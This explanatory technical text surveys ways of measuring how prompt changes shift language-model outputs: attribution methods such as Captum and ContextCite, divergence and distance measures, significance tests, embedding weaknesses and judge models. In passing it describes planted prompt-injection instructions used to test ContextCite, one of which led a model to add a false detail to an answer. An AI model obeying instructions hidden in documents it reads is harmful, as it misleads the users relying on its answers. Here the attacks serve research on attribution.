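*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends Captum, an open-source library of importance methods, to generated text. Captum's standard score is the summed log-probability of a fixed response. The analyst marks the parts of the prompt to test and gives each a replacement. Leave-one-out then works as before, with the log-probability as $u$, and Captum can also estimate Shapley values.

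In Miglani and colleagues' main example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and ends with "His personal interests include". The replacements are "Sarah", "doctor", "Seattle", "Washington" and "Her". They recommend replacements that keep the text natural, because a model can behave unpredictably on unnatural text. Replacing only the token "Palm", for instance, would create a city that doesn't exist.

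Opposite effects within one response can cancel out when the shifts are summed. For the fixed response "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", "Palm Coast" had a Shapley value of 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. The value for golf means that Palm Coast makes golf about 2.9 times as likely as Seattle does. The three values add up to −0.07, so an analyst who saw only the total would think that the city hardly matters.

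The analyst can supply the response or let the software generate one. By default, the software generates a single response without sampling, according to Captum's documentation for these functions, *LLM Attribution Classes*. The scores then show what supports that response, which may not be typical of what the model writes.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used Captum to check whether models' explanations depend on the same words in the prompt as their answers do. They scored about 428,000 free-text explanations by summed log-probability. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the word scores for the answers and those for the explanations was 0.18 with the attribution method LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. Both methods started from the same score, so choosing a score doesn't determine how to divide it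 among the words.

### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs a separate pass for every part of the prompt, which is slow when the prompt contains a long document. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the scores from far fewer passes. They split the document into sentences and create 32 shortened versions, keeping each sentence with probability one half. For each version they compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original response, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. They then fit a linear model to the results:

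$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the importance of sentence $i$. The left-hand side is the *logit* of the probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it because a linear model's predictions can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. For an unlikely response, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability (both are −6.91 for a probability of 0.001), so on long texts the weights are effectively shifts in log-probability. The two measures differ for near-certain statements, where a fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.90 lowers the log-probability by 0.09 but the logit by 1.69.

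Normally, 32 data points would be too few to fit 98 weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues can do it with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

The linear model can fail when several sentences contain the same information, since the response then changes only if all of them are missing. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbors, for example when the next one begins with "He". To guard against the first problem, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few shortened versions out of the fit and checking how well the weights predict them.

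The ContextCite paper tests its method with two measures. The *top-k log-probability drop* is how much the response's log-probability falls when the $k$ highest-scoring sentences are deleted. The *linear datamodeling score* is computed by adding up the sentence scores in each of several random subsets of the context, then taking the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the response. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering question answering and news summaries, ContextCite using 32 versions of the context matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning.

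Both tests use the probability of the same fixed response, so they show how well the scores predict log-probability shifts but not whether those shifts are the right thing to measure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this circularity by planting hidden instructions in documents. In one set of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90.

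#### Faster estimates

Later methods mostly reduce the number of passes. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses earlier results to choose each new deletion, and it uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. In one comparison with equal numbers of model calls, deleting its top three segments lowered this average by 0.92, compared with 0.80 for ContextCite's top three and 0.11 for three random segments.

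Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values with a number of passes that depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. They give each token a setting that can vary continuously from fully present to fully removed, and use a single backward pass to measure how the score responds to a small change in each setting. Removing a token is a large change, so they also estimate the curved part of the response by changing all the settings at once in random directions. Finally, they compute the exact value for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

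Their accuracy guarantee requires the curved part to shrink quickly at higher orders, a condition they call stability. They found signs of it in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on a simple retrieval task. It is still unknown whether stability holds for long essays from large models.

#### Content the model already knows

A document can score low because it doesn't support the answer or because the model already knows the answer without it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a document that correctly describes a command in an old version of a programming library. If the model learned the command in training, deleting the document barely changes the answer, so the document scores near zero even though it supports the answer.

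Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three other methods by comparing each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning the model on relevant material. For Llama-3-8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They call this unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That objection is fair if the goal is to find supporting evidence, but a low score is correct for measuring what drives the response, since the model would have written much the same thing without the passage. A low score does not mean that the passage is irrelevant to the topic.

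### From one response to the whole distribution

Each shift is measured for one response, and another response can give a very different result. In the job-advice example, the plain question is the original condition, and one wording represents each kind of answer.

| Response | Probability for the plain question | Shift from adding the opinion | Shift from adding the greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
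| Blunt encouragement | 0.30 | −0.51 | +1.79 |
| Courteous encouragement | 0.20 | −0.41 | −0.81 |
| Discouragement | 0.50 | +0.92 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.22 | 0.38 |

The greeting has the larger shift for both encouraging responses, and the opinion has the larger one for the discouraging response.

The obvious remedy is to average the shift over many responses from the original condition. Write $p(r)$ for the probability of a response in that condition and $q(r)$ for its probability in the changed one. Then

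$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}[\Delta(r)] = \sum_r p(r) \log \frac{p(r)}{q(r)} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can't be negative, which follows from the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_r p(r) \log \frac{q(r)}{p(r)} \le \sum_r p(r)\left(\frac{q(r)}{p(r)} - 1\right) \le 1 - 1 = 0$$

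The average shift is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it reflects every kind of change, including changes that a particular readout would miss. It measures the size of the change but not its direction, although single shifts can be positive or negative.

The divergence also depends on which condition supplies the responses. If they come from the changed conditions instead, the figures are 0.19 for the opinion and 0.28 for the greeting. The gap can be much wider if, for example, a phrase appears in half of the responses with a driver and in one in a million without it. The divergence calculated only from whether the phrase appears is then 6.2 nats if the responses come from the condition with the driver and 0.69 nats if they come from the condition without it. An analyst who reports an average shift should say which condition the responses came from.

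#### Estimating the divergence

Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so the usual method is to sample some responses, compute the shift for each, and take the mean. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this estimate is correct on average but very noisy, and can even be negative. In the job-advice example, it takes about 350 responses to separate the opinion's 0.22 from the greeting's 0.38 by two standard errors. The shift for one fixed response has no sampling noise, but an estimate for responses in general does.

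Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by using the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token at each position in a sampled response, where the simple method uses only the probability of the token drawn. They compute the exact divergence between the two conditions' next-token probabilities at each position and add up the results. This estimate is still correct on average, is never noisier than the simple one, and requires no extra passes. If the three kinds of job advice begin with different tokens, the first position gives 0.22 for the opinion, whichever response the analyst drew, and the later positions add nothing.

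### Paraphrases count as different outputs

The greeting has the larger divergence even though it changes only the tone, while the opinion changes the advice. This is because each probability is for an exact sequence of tokens, so "See a lawyer" and "Consult an attorney" count as no more alike than any other two responses.

The analyst can separate wording from content by sorting the responses into kinds. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities of the kinds in the two conditions, and let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the distributions of responses within kind $k$. The divergence splits exactly into two parts:

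$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \sum_k P(k)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q_k)$$

When the two kinds are encouragement and discouragement, the first part is the change in advice and the second is the change in wording. Of the opinion's total of 0.224, 0.223 comes from advice and 0.001 from wording. The greeting's total of 0.375 comes entirely from wording.

This works, but the analyst has to decide which responses count as the same kind, and that decision is a readout. For real text, the analyst also has to generate responses in both conditions to estimate how common each kind is, which gives up most of the convenience of rescoring. A check that takes less work is to delete the highest-scoring passages, regenerate the response, and see whether its meaning changed. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* does this with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity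 in meaning. Sensitivity to wording is an advantage when the analyst wants to study tone.

### Length affects sums and averages differently

A summed shift tends to grow with the length of the response, because small changes add up. Dividing by the number of tokens prevents this but dilutes changes that affect only a few words.

| Change | Summed shift | Per-token shift |
|---|---|---|
| The first of 50 tokens becomes ten times less likely | 2.3 | 0.046 |
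| Each of 500 tokens becomes 2% less likely | 10.1 | 0.020 |

The first change might be a switch between "Yes" and "No" at the start of an answer, and the second a slight drift in style. The drift ranks higher by the sum, but the switch ranks higher by the average.

Dividing each shift by the response's length doesn't affect the ranking of drivers for one fixed response, since every shift is divided by the same number. It matters when the analyst combines responses of different lengths. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer half the time and a ten-token answer half the time, and a driver changes these shares to 80% and 20%. The summed shifts are −0.47 and +0.92, and their average is the divergence, 0.22. The per-token shifts are −0.47 and +0.09, which average −0.19. An average of per-token shifts is therefore not a divergence and can be negative even when the responses changed a lot. Dividing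 the average summed shift by the average length gives a result that is never negative.

Dilution can also hide a driver in practice. One of the hidden instructions Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted was to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese player. The model added this false detail to an otherwise ordinary answer, but ContextCite did not rank the instruction first, plausibly because most of the answer depended on other sentences in the context. To avoid this problem, researchers can score only the statement of interest, which ContextCite allows, or examine each token's shift before summing.

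### Later tokens are predictable from earlier ones

Scoring a single statement creates a different problem, because the model sees the earlier part of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the year of birth from the document makes the first sentence much less likely, but barely changes the probability of the second, which follows from the first. ContextCite might then find no source for the age, although it came from the document.

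The same thing happens within a sentence, which is why Nguyen's settings give different results for the earlier "Go for it" example. The opinion shifts the phrase's log-probability by 0.98 nats, all of it on "Go", so the sum is correct but the average over the three tokens is only 0.33 nats.

Scoring the whole response avoids the problem but causes the dilution described above. Another option is to trace the influence back in stages, first from the age to the sentence about 1990 and then from that sentence to the document. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite recursively in this way across the turns of a conversation. Each application takes 64 passes over the conversation, so long chains require a lot of computation.

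### Effects too small to sample

Rescoring needs no second model to interpret the responses, and it can detect effects that would take thousands of sampled responses to detect by regenerating. Suppose a driver raises the probability of a one-token answer from 1% to 2%. By Miller's formula, regenerating needs about 2,300 responses per condition for an 80% chance of detecting this change. Rescoring takes two passes and measures it as a shift of 0.69 nats.

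Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured this advantage on a related problem, detecting when a company has changed the model behind its service without announcing it. They sent the single letter "x", requested one token of output, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These varied slightly between identical requests, for the hardware reasons described earlier, so they averaged the log-probabilities over ten requests to each version and compared the difference between the averages with what random regrouping of the requests would produce.

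The tests covered 290 altered versions of five open models. When some of a model's weights were removed at random or by size, comparing log-probabilities reliably detected the loss of about one weight in a thousand. A method that compares sampled 50-token responses detected the change only when half of the weights were missing. Comparing log-probabilities also detected a single step of fine-tuning.

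Almost any edit to a prompt, even adding a comma, will shift the probability of a fixed response somewhat, so a nonzero shift is weak evidence that a driver matters. It helps to compare the driver's shift with the shifts from a few neutral edits.

### Access to probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities, and those endpoints gave them only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. This rules out the exact calculation that Amini and colleagues propose. Even simple rescoring may not be possible, because it requires the probability of a text that the analyst supplies, not one that the model has just generated.

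Newer models can restrict access to log-probabilities more than older ones. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2* states that GPT-5.2 returns them only with reasoning turned off, and that requesting them from the original GPT-5 models produces an error. A user on Google's developer forum, who had been getting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, reports that newer models don't return them in the post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.

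Reasoning models raise a further difficulty even when the analyst has full access. The model writes a chain of reasoning $z$ before the response, so the probability of the response is a sum over every chain it might have written:

$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(r \mid c, z)$$

No one can compute this sum exactly. Fixing one chain and rescoring the response misses any influence the driver has through the reasoning, much as scoring "for it" missed the influence that came through "Go".

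If a model is available only through a closed service, researchers can rescore its responses with an open model. The shifts then show what the open model depends on, which may differ from what drives the model that wrote the responses.

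## Distances between sets of responses

An analyst who can't get log-probabilities, or who doesn't want paraphrases to count as different responses, can generate responses in each condition and measure how far apart the texts are. This *behavioral distance* measures how much the responses changed, but not in what way.

### Comparing two texts

The simplest distances count shared words. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. "See a lawyer before you sign" and "See a lawyer after you sign" share five of seven words, a similarity of 0.71, although they give opposite advice. "Consult an attorney first" gives the same advice as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so the similarity is 0. BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores for translations and summaries, have the same weakness, although they also count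 shared sequences of words.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network produces it, after training that moves texts with similar meanings closer together. Analysts usually compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \qquad \text{cosine distance} = 1 - \cos(u, v)$$

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

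BERTScore compares two texts using an embedding of each token in its context. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, so "lawyer" can match "attorney", and averages these similarities. It then does the same in the opposite direction and combines the two averages.

Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The result depends on the order of the texts. For example, "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is ...", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it doesn't mention a shirt (Adeola, 2026, *Focus On Facts*). For a symmetric comparison, an analyst can treat two responses as equivalent only if each entails the other. This standard is strict for long responses, since one extra piece of advice breaks the equivalence.

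### Two answers to the same prompt also differ

Responses vary from one draw to the next, so an analyst cannot infer anything about a driver from the distance between two single answers without comparing it with the distance between two answers to the same prompt.

The job-advice example shows how large this problem is. Suppose the two kinds of encouragement are 0.1 apart, each is 0.2 from discouragement, and answers of the same kind are identical. With the earlier probabilities, the average distance is 0.112 between two answers to the plain question and 0.119 between an answer to the plain question and an answer to the version with the opinion. If the opinion had no effect, the second average would still be 0.112.

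*Energy distance* corrects for this by subtracting the average distances within each condition. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent responses from one condition, $Y$ and $Y'$ two from the other, and $d$ the distance between two texts:

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(X, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(X, X')] - \mathbb{E}[d(Y, Y')]$$

| Driver | Between conditions | Within the plain question | Within the changed prompt | Energy distance |
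|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | 0.1190 | 0.1120 | 0.0940 | 0.0320 |
| Polite greeting | 0.1145 | 0.1120 | 0.1045 | 0.0125 |

Under energy distance, the opinion scores more than twice as high as the greeting, whereas the average log-probability shift ranked the greeting first. The greeting scores lower here because it only replaces one kind of encouragement with another, and the two kinds are close together.

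That result depends on the embedding. If $\delta_k$ is the change in the probability of answer kind $k$, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{E} = -\sum_{j,k} \delta_j\, \delta_k\, d_{jk}$$

For the greeting, only the two kinds of encouragement change, so the score is 2 × 0.25² × 0.1 = 0.0125, regardless of where the embedding puts discouragement. The opinion's score depends heavily on the distance to discouragement. If the embedding puts discouragement only 0.05 from each kind of encouragement, the opinion's score falls to 0.005 and the greeting becomes the stronger driver, even though the model's answers are the same.

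#### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a closely related measure that uses a similarity function $k$, called a kernel, in place of a distance:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)]$$

If $k$ is 1 minus the distance, the ones cancel and the result is exactly the energy distance. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026) notes that the two measures are equivalent more generally, for suitable pairs of distances and kernels.

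The choice of distance determines which changes the measure can detect. With cosine distance and embeddings scaled to length 1, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two conditions' average embeddings, so it misses a driver that changes the mix of responses but not their average embedding. With ordinary straight-line distance, the formula gives zero only when the embeddings have the same distribution in both conditions.

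Small samples also inflate the energy distance. The usual sample formula, set out in *Persistent Convolution* (2026), includes each response's distance to itself. These distances are zero, so they lower the within-condition averages and raise the result. With 20 responses per condition in the job-advice example, a driver with no effect would score 0.011 on average, nearly as much as the greeting's true score. The analyst can leave out these self-comparisons but still needs to know how large a score chance alone could produce.

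### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a significance test for this purpose, which they call *distribution-based perturbation analysis*. It works on any model that returns text:

1. The analyst samples $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ responses to the changed one.
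2. The analyst embeds the responses and computes two collections of cosine similarities. $P_0$ covers every pair of responses to the original prompt, and $P_1$ covers every pair with one response from each condition. With $k = 20$, these contain 190 and 400 similarities.
3. The analyst computes how much the two collections differ. This is the *test statistic*.
4. A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a statistic at least that large.

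For the third step, Rauba and colleagues use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It compares each collection with the average of the two, $M$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section:

$$\text{JSD}(P_0, P_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_1)$$

The distance is 0 when the two collections have the same distribution, and it has a fixed maximum. Exact similarities rarely repeat, so the analyst has to sort them into bins before computing the distance.

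The permutation test relies on the fact that if the change to the prompt had no effect, it wouldn't matter which responses came from which prompt. The analyst pools all $2k$ responses, splits them at random into two groups of $k$, and recomputes the statistic. After repeating this $B$ times, the analyst calculates the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random splits with a statistic at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

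If 12 of 999 random splits give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The test reuses the same responses, so it requires no further calls to the model.

The analyst has to shuffle the responses rather than the similarities, because each response contributes to many similarities, so the similarities aren't independent. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) presented an earlier version of the method that shuffled the similarities, and the 2025 paper corrected this.

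To limit false positives when testing many drivers, Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Testing each of 20 sentences in a prompt would lower a 5% threshold to 0.25%. With $B$ random splits, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(1+B)$, so reaching 0.25% takes at least 399 splits.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) combines several prompts by computing an energy distance for each prompt and adding up the distances. It makes the random splits within each prompt, so differences between the prompts' topics can't be mistaken for an effect.

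#### Eight roles and a health question

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by asking models a health question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to change the answers little and four others (comedian, robot from the future, child, and reviewer for the NeurIPS conference) to change them more. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the other four, the comedian (0.32) and the reviewer (0.28) had a significant effect on GPT-4, and three had one on GPT-3.5.

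The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret, because even a role with no effect would get a positive score. The divergence can't be negative, and two finite collections of similarities always differ somewhat. "Doctor" scored 0.22 for GPT-4 without being significant, and the lowest of the 72 scores across nine models was 0.12. The scores are therefore only meaningful when compared with those from the random splits.

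#### What a non-significant result does not show

"Child" scored 0.27 for GPT-4, which was not significant. Rauba and colleagues caution that a non-significant result means only that the test found no change in meaning *under the chosen similarity function*. The full distributions of text could still differ, so the result does not show that telling GPT-4 to act as a child leaves its health advice unchanged.

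The sample may also be too small. When they lengthened the prompts, none of the eight roles had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens, although most of the non-medical roles had one at 200 and 300. The role may have mattered less in a long prompt, or its effect may have become too small for the test to detect.

Another gap arises because the statistic never compares responses to the changed prompt with each other. Half of the answers to the plain job question encourage quitting, so two of them disagree about quitting 50% of the time. When the prompt includes the user's opinion, 80% of answers encourage quitting. An answer to this prompt and an answer to the plain one disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 50%. If the embedding captured only the recommendation, $P_0$ and $P_1$ would have the same distribution, and the test would have no power to detect the 30-point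 change in advice.

Energy distance avoids this because it includes pairs of responses from the changed condition, which disagree only 32% of the time. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses energy distance to score the importance of each token in a prompt. It replaces one token at a time with similar tokens and averages the resulting distances. In a request for legal advice, for example, a high score for the person's name would be a reason to investigate.

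The choice of embedding and distance can also decide which results are significant. Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with different choices of each:

| What varied | Choice | Significant medical roles (of 4) | Significant other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$ | Jensen–Shannon | 0 | 2 |
| | Wasserstein | 0 | 3 |
| | Energy (cosine) | 4 | 4 |
| Embedding model | Ada | 0 | 3 |
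| | Jasper, Stella or Kalm | 4 | 4 |

They describe significance as comparatively consistent across distance measures, but these counts show that whether "doctor" is significant depends on the setup. The rankings are more stable, with "child" and "comedian" near the top in most setups. It is also unclear which setup is right about the medical roles. The expectation that they shouldn't matter is plausible, but telling a model to act as a doctor may well change how it writes.

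#### What a significant result does not show

With enough responses, even a trivial edit to a prompt can have a statistically significant effect. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great. The model answered yes about 87% of the time when his name was written "RA Fisher" and 95% when it was written "R.A. Fisher". The researchers collected 168,700 responses per version, but by Miller's formula about 210 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

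Acharyya and colleagues therefore replace the original prompt with a collection of rewordings that the user considers equivalent. For yes-or-no answers, their test finds an effect only if the new prompt's rate is far enough from the rate of *every* rewording in the sample, so each additional rewording raises the chance of missing a real effect. For longer texts, the analyst can compare a driver's energy distance with those of a few neutral edits, as with log-probability shifts.

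### What embeddings miss

The job-advice ranking reversed when the embedding put discouragement close to encouragement. This could easily happen with a real embedding, because "I'd go ahead" and "I wouldn't go ahead" differ by only one word.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which MPNet, a popular embedding model, scored "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). Fine-tuning on examples of negation and hedging changed these scores to 0.39 and 0.85. On a search test in which the queries differ in negation, MPNet got 8% right and the fine-tuned model got 41%, while guessing would get 25%.

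Negating one of two sentences can even raise their similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two versions of a long sentence about grant funding that differed only in the words "very well". Negating one version raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

These failures affect working software. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a component that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing and raises an alarm if the similarity falls below 0.60. The component caught none of 56 changes that altered the meaning. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", and the two instructions had a similarity of 0.96.

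Frias argues that tests of this kind can make embeddings look worse than they are. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. A test that compares typical reversals with typical paraphrases therefore can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of word overlap. When Frias matched the pairs on word overlap, the two best of nine embedding setups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. So some embeddings contain information about negation, but differences in wording can outweigh it. The test sets had only ten pairs of each type, labeled by a single annotator.

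An entailment model did little better in the same study. It scored 0.83 on one set of instructions and 0.53 on a set from a separate writing session (chance is 0.50).

Embeddings do well on more ordinary comparisons. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), several leading embedding models scored between 88 and 89 on standard sentence-similarity tests, about the same as the large language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 88.5. But a driver may change the kind of detail that those tests rarely cover.

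#### Style and length

Adeola tested how much embeddings reflect wording compared with facts. For each of 8,327 texts, a language model wrote a longer version with the same facts and a near-copy with one fact changed, for instance replacing magnesium with beryllium. A small embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original than the longer version in 99.58% of cases. The average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the near-copies and 0.83 for the longer versions.

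Length partly explained the gap, which grew as the rewrites got longer. A driver that only makes responses longer could therefore produce a large distance. After fine-tuning to put facts first, the model still picked the near-copy in about 71% of cases.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain the problem with a simple decomposition. Even if an embedding kept the content $c$ and everything else $z$ (such as style and length) in separate coordinates, the squared straight-line distance would add them together:

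$$\|e_1 - e_2\|^2 = \|c_1 - c_2\|^2 + \|z_1 - z_2\|^2$$

If a driver moves the content by 0.1 and the style by 0.3, the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and 90% of it comes from style. A reader can't work out this split from the total alone.

Li and colleagues suggest reducing unwanted differences before embedding, by rewriting texts to a similar length and tone or by extracting only the relevant passages. In the job-advice example, an analyst could keep only the recommendation from each answer, which would bring the greeting's score close to zero. But the analyst must then decide in advance which changes count, which makes the distance less general. Separating style from content within the embedding is also difficult. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) tried this with news headlines and found that the "style" part mostly captured grammatical structure.

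### The maximally contrasting feature

A large distance does not identify what changed. To find out, Wibisono and Wang propose searching for the readout with the largest effect, which they call the *maximally contrasting feature*. The search covers only readouts with values between 0 and 1, because otherwise multiplying any readout by 1,000 would make its effect 1,000 times larger.

If the search could consider every such readout, the best one would be easy to describe. As shown earlier, the effect $\theta(g)$ is the sum of $g(k)\,\delta_k$ over all kinds of response, so each value $g(k)$ affects only one term. To make the sum as large as possible, $g(k)$ should be 1 wherever the driver makes the response more likely and 0 wherever it makes it less likely. The largest effect is then the sum of the positive changes. Because probabilities add up to 1 in both conditions, the positive and negative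 changes cancel, so this sum is half the total of all the changes without their signs:

$$\max_g \theta(g) = \sum_{k:\,\delta_k > 0} \delta_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\delta_k|$$

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance*, a standard distance between probability distributions. In the job-advice example, this distance is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 for the opinion and 0.25 for the greeting. The best readout for the opinion equals 1 for either kind of encouragement, and the best readout for the greeting equals 1 only for courteous encouragement.

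This distance can therefore be read as the driver's effect on the property it affects most. The driver cannot have a larger effect, in either direction, on any readout between 0 and 1. MMD can similarly be read as the driver's largest effect on any readout that varies smoothly with the embedding.

The total variation distance also limits how well anyone could guess which prompt produced a response. If each prompt produced half of the responses, the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_g \theta(g)$, or 65% for the opinion and 62.5% for the greeting.

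#### Learning the readout from text

For real text, the search has to be narrower. Two long responses are almost never identical, so a readout could memorize which texts came from which condition and appear to have an effect of 1. Even with unlimited data, slight changes in word choice add up over a long response until the conditions are easy to tell apart. Wibisono and Wang therefore embed each response and train a neural network to score the embeddings between 0 and 1 so that the conditions' average scores differ as much as possible. The analyst then reads high- and low-scoring responses to work out what the network has learned.

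To check this, they built an experiment with a known correct answer. They used formal and informal sentences, some with a question mark or exclamation mark, and controlled which of these properties the treatment changed. The table gives the average score the learned readout assigned to each type of sentence.

| What the treatment changed | Informal, unmarked | Informal, marked | Formal, unmarked | Formal, marked |
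|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality and punctuation | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.204 | 0.940 |
| Punctuation only | 0.091 | 0.954 | 0.081 | 0.935 |
| Formality only | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.962 | 0.969 |

The readout found the right property each time. In the second row, it gave high scores to sentences with a question mark or exclamation mark, regardless of formality.

The second row also shows the method's main risk, which is finding a large but uninteresting contrast. Suppose a driver raises the share of responses with exclamation marks from 20% to 60%, and the share that recommend quitting from 50% to 60%. The search would mostly pick up the punctuation, because its effect is four times as large. The change in advice matters more to the user, but the calculation doesn't account for that.

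Wibisono and Wang also offer a version with a budget, in which the readout selects only a fixed share of all responses, starting with those whose probability rose most relative to how common they are. In the job-advice example, with equal numbers of responses from the two conditions, blunt encouragement makes up 40% of the total. A budget of 40% would therefore select only blunt encouragement, as the opinion's clearest effect, and leave out courteous encouragement, which rose less. The budget makes the result easier to interpret, but the readout would still favor exclamation marks over advice.

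Another way to interpret a readout is to move a response's embedding in the direction that raises its score and turn the result back into text. In a related experiment on formality, this raised an average formality score from about 0.15 to 0.82. However, one published example turned "MARRIAGE WONT CHANGE A THING EITHER WAY!" into "Marriage Will Change in Another Way," which is more formal but loses the negation.

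Wibisono and Wang describe the method as exploratory because a name such as "formality" is the analyst's interpretation of the learned score. The score may also combine properties that tend to occur together, such as formality and politeness. Confirming a particular change still requires a fixed readout and a new batch of responses.

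## Judge models and errors that differ between conditions

Applying a fixed readout such as "encourages quitting" means labeling every response. People can label a few hundred, but an experiment with many drivers and prompts may produce tens of thousands, so researchers often use a judge model instead.

### Building a judge

The analyst first writes a rubric that defines the property and explains how to treat borderline cases. A rubric for the job-advice example might count an answer as encouragement if it recommends quitting on some condition ("once you have six months of savings"), but not if it only lists pros and cons. The judge model then receives the rubric, the user's question and one response, and returns a label. The analyst should keep the driver out of this material where possible. For example, if the driver is the user's stated opinion, the judge should get the question without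 that opinion for every response, because the opinion could otherwise affect the label directly.

With a yes-or-no label, the effect is easy to interpret because it is the change in the share of responses with the property. A numerical scale can record degrees, but judges tend to use only part of it. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts. On a ten-point scale, some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 even to the worse response in each pair. On a five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored the better response higher in only 50.1% of pairs and gave both the same score in another 42.5%. A driver that makes good answers slightly better could easily leave such scores unchanged.

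One remedy is to use the judge's token probabilities. If $p(i)$ is the probability that the judge's next token is the score $i$, the weighted score on a ten-point scale is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,p(i)$$

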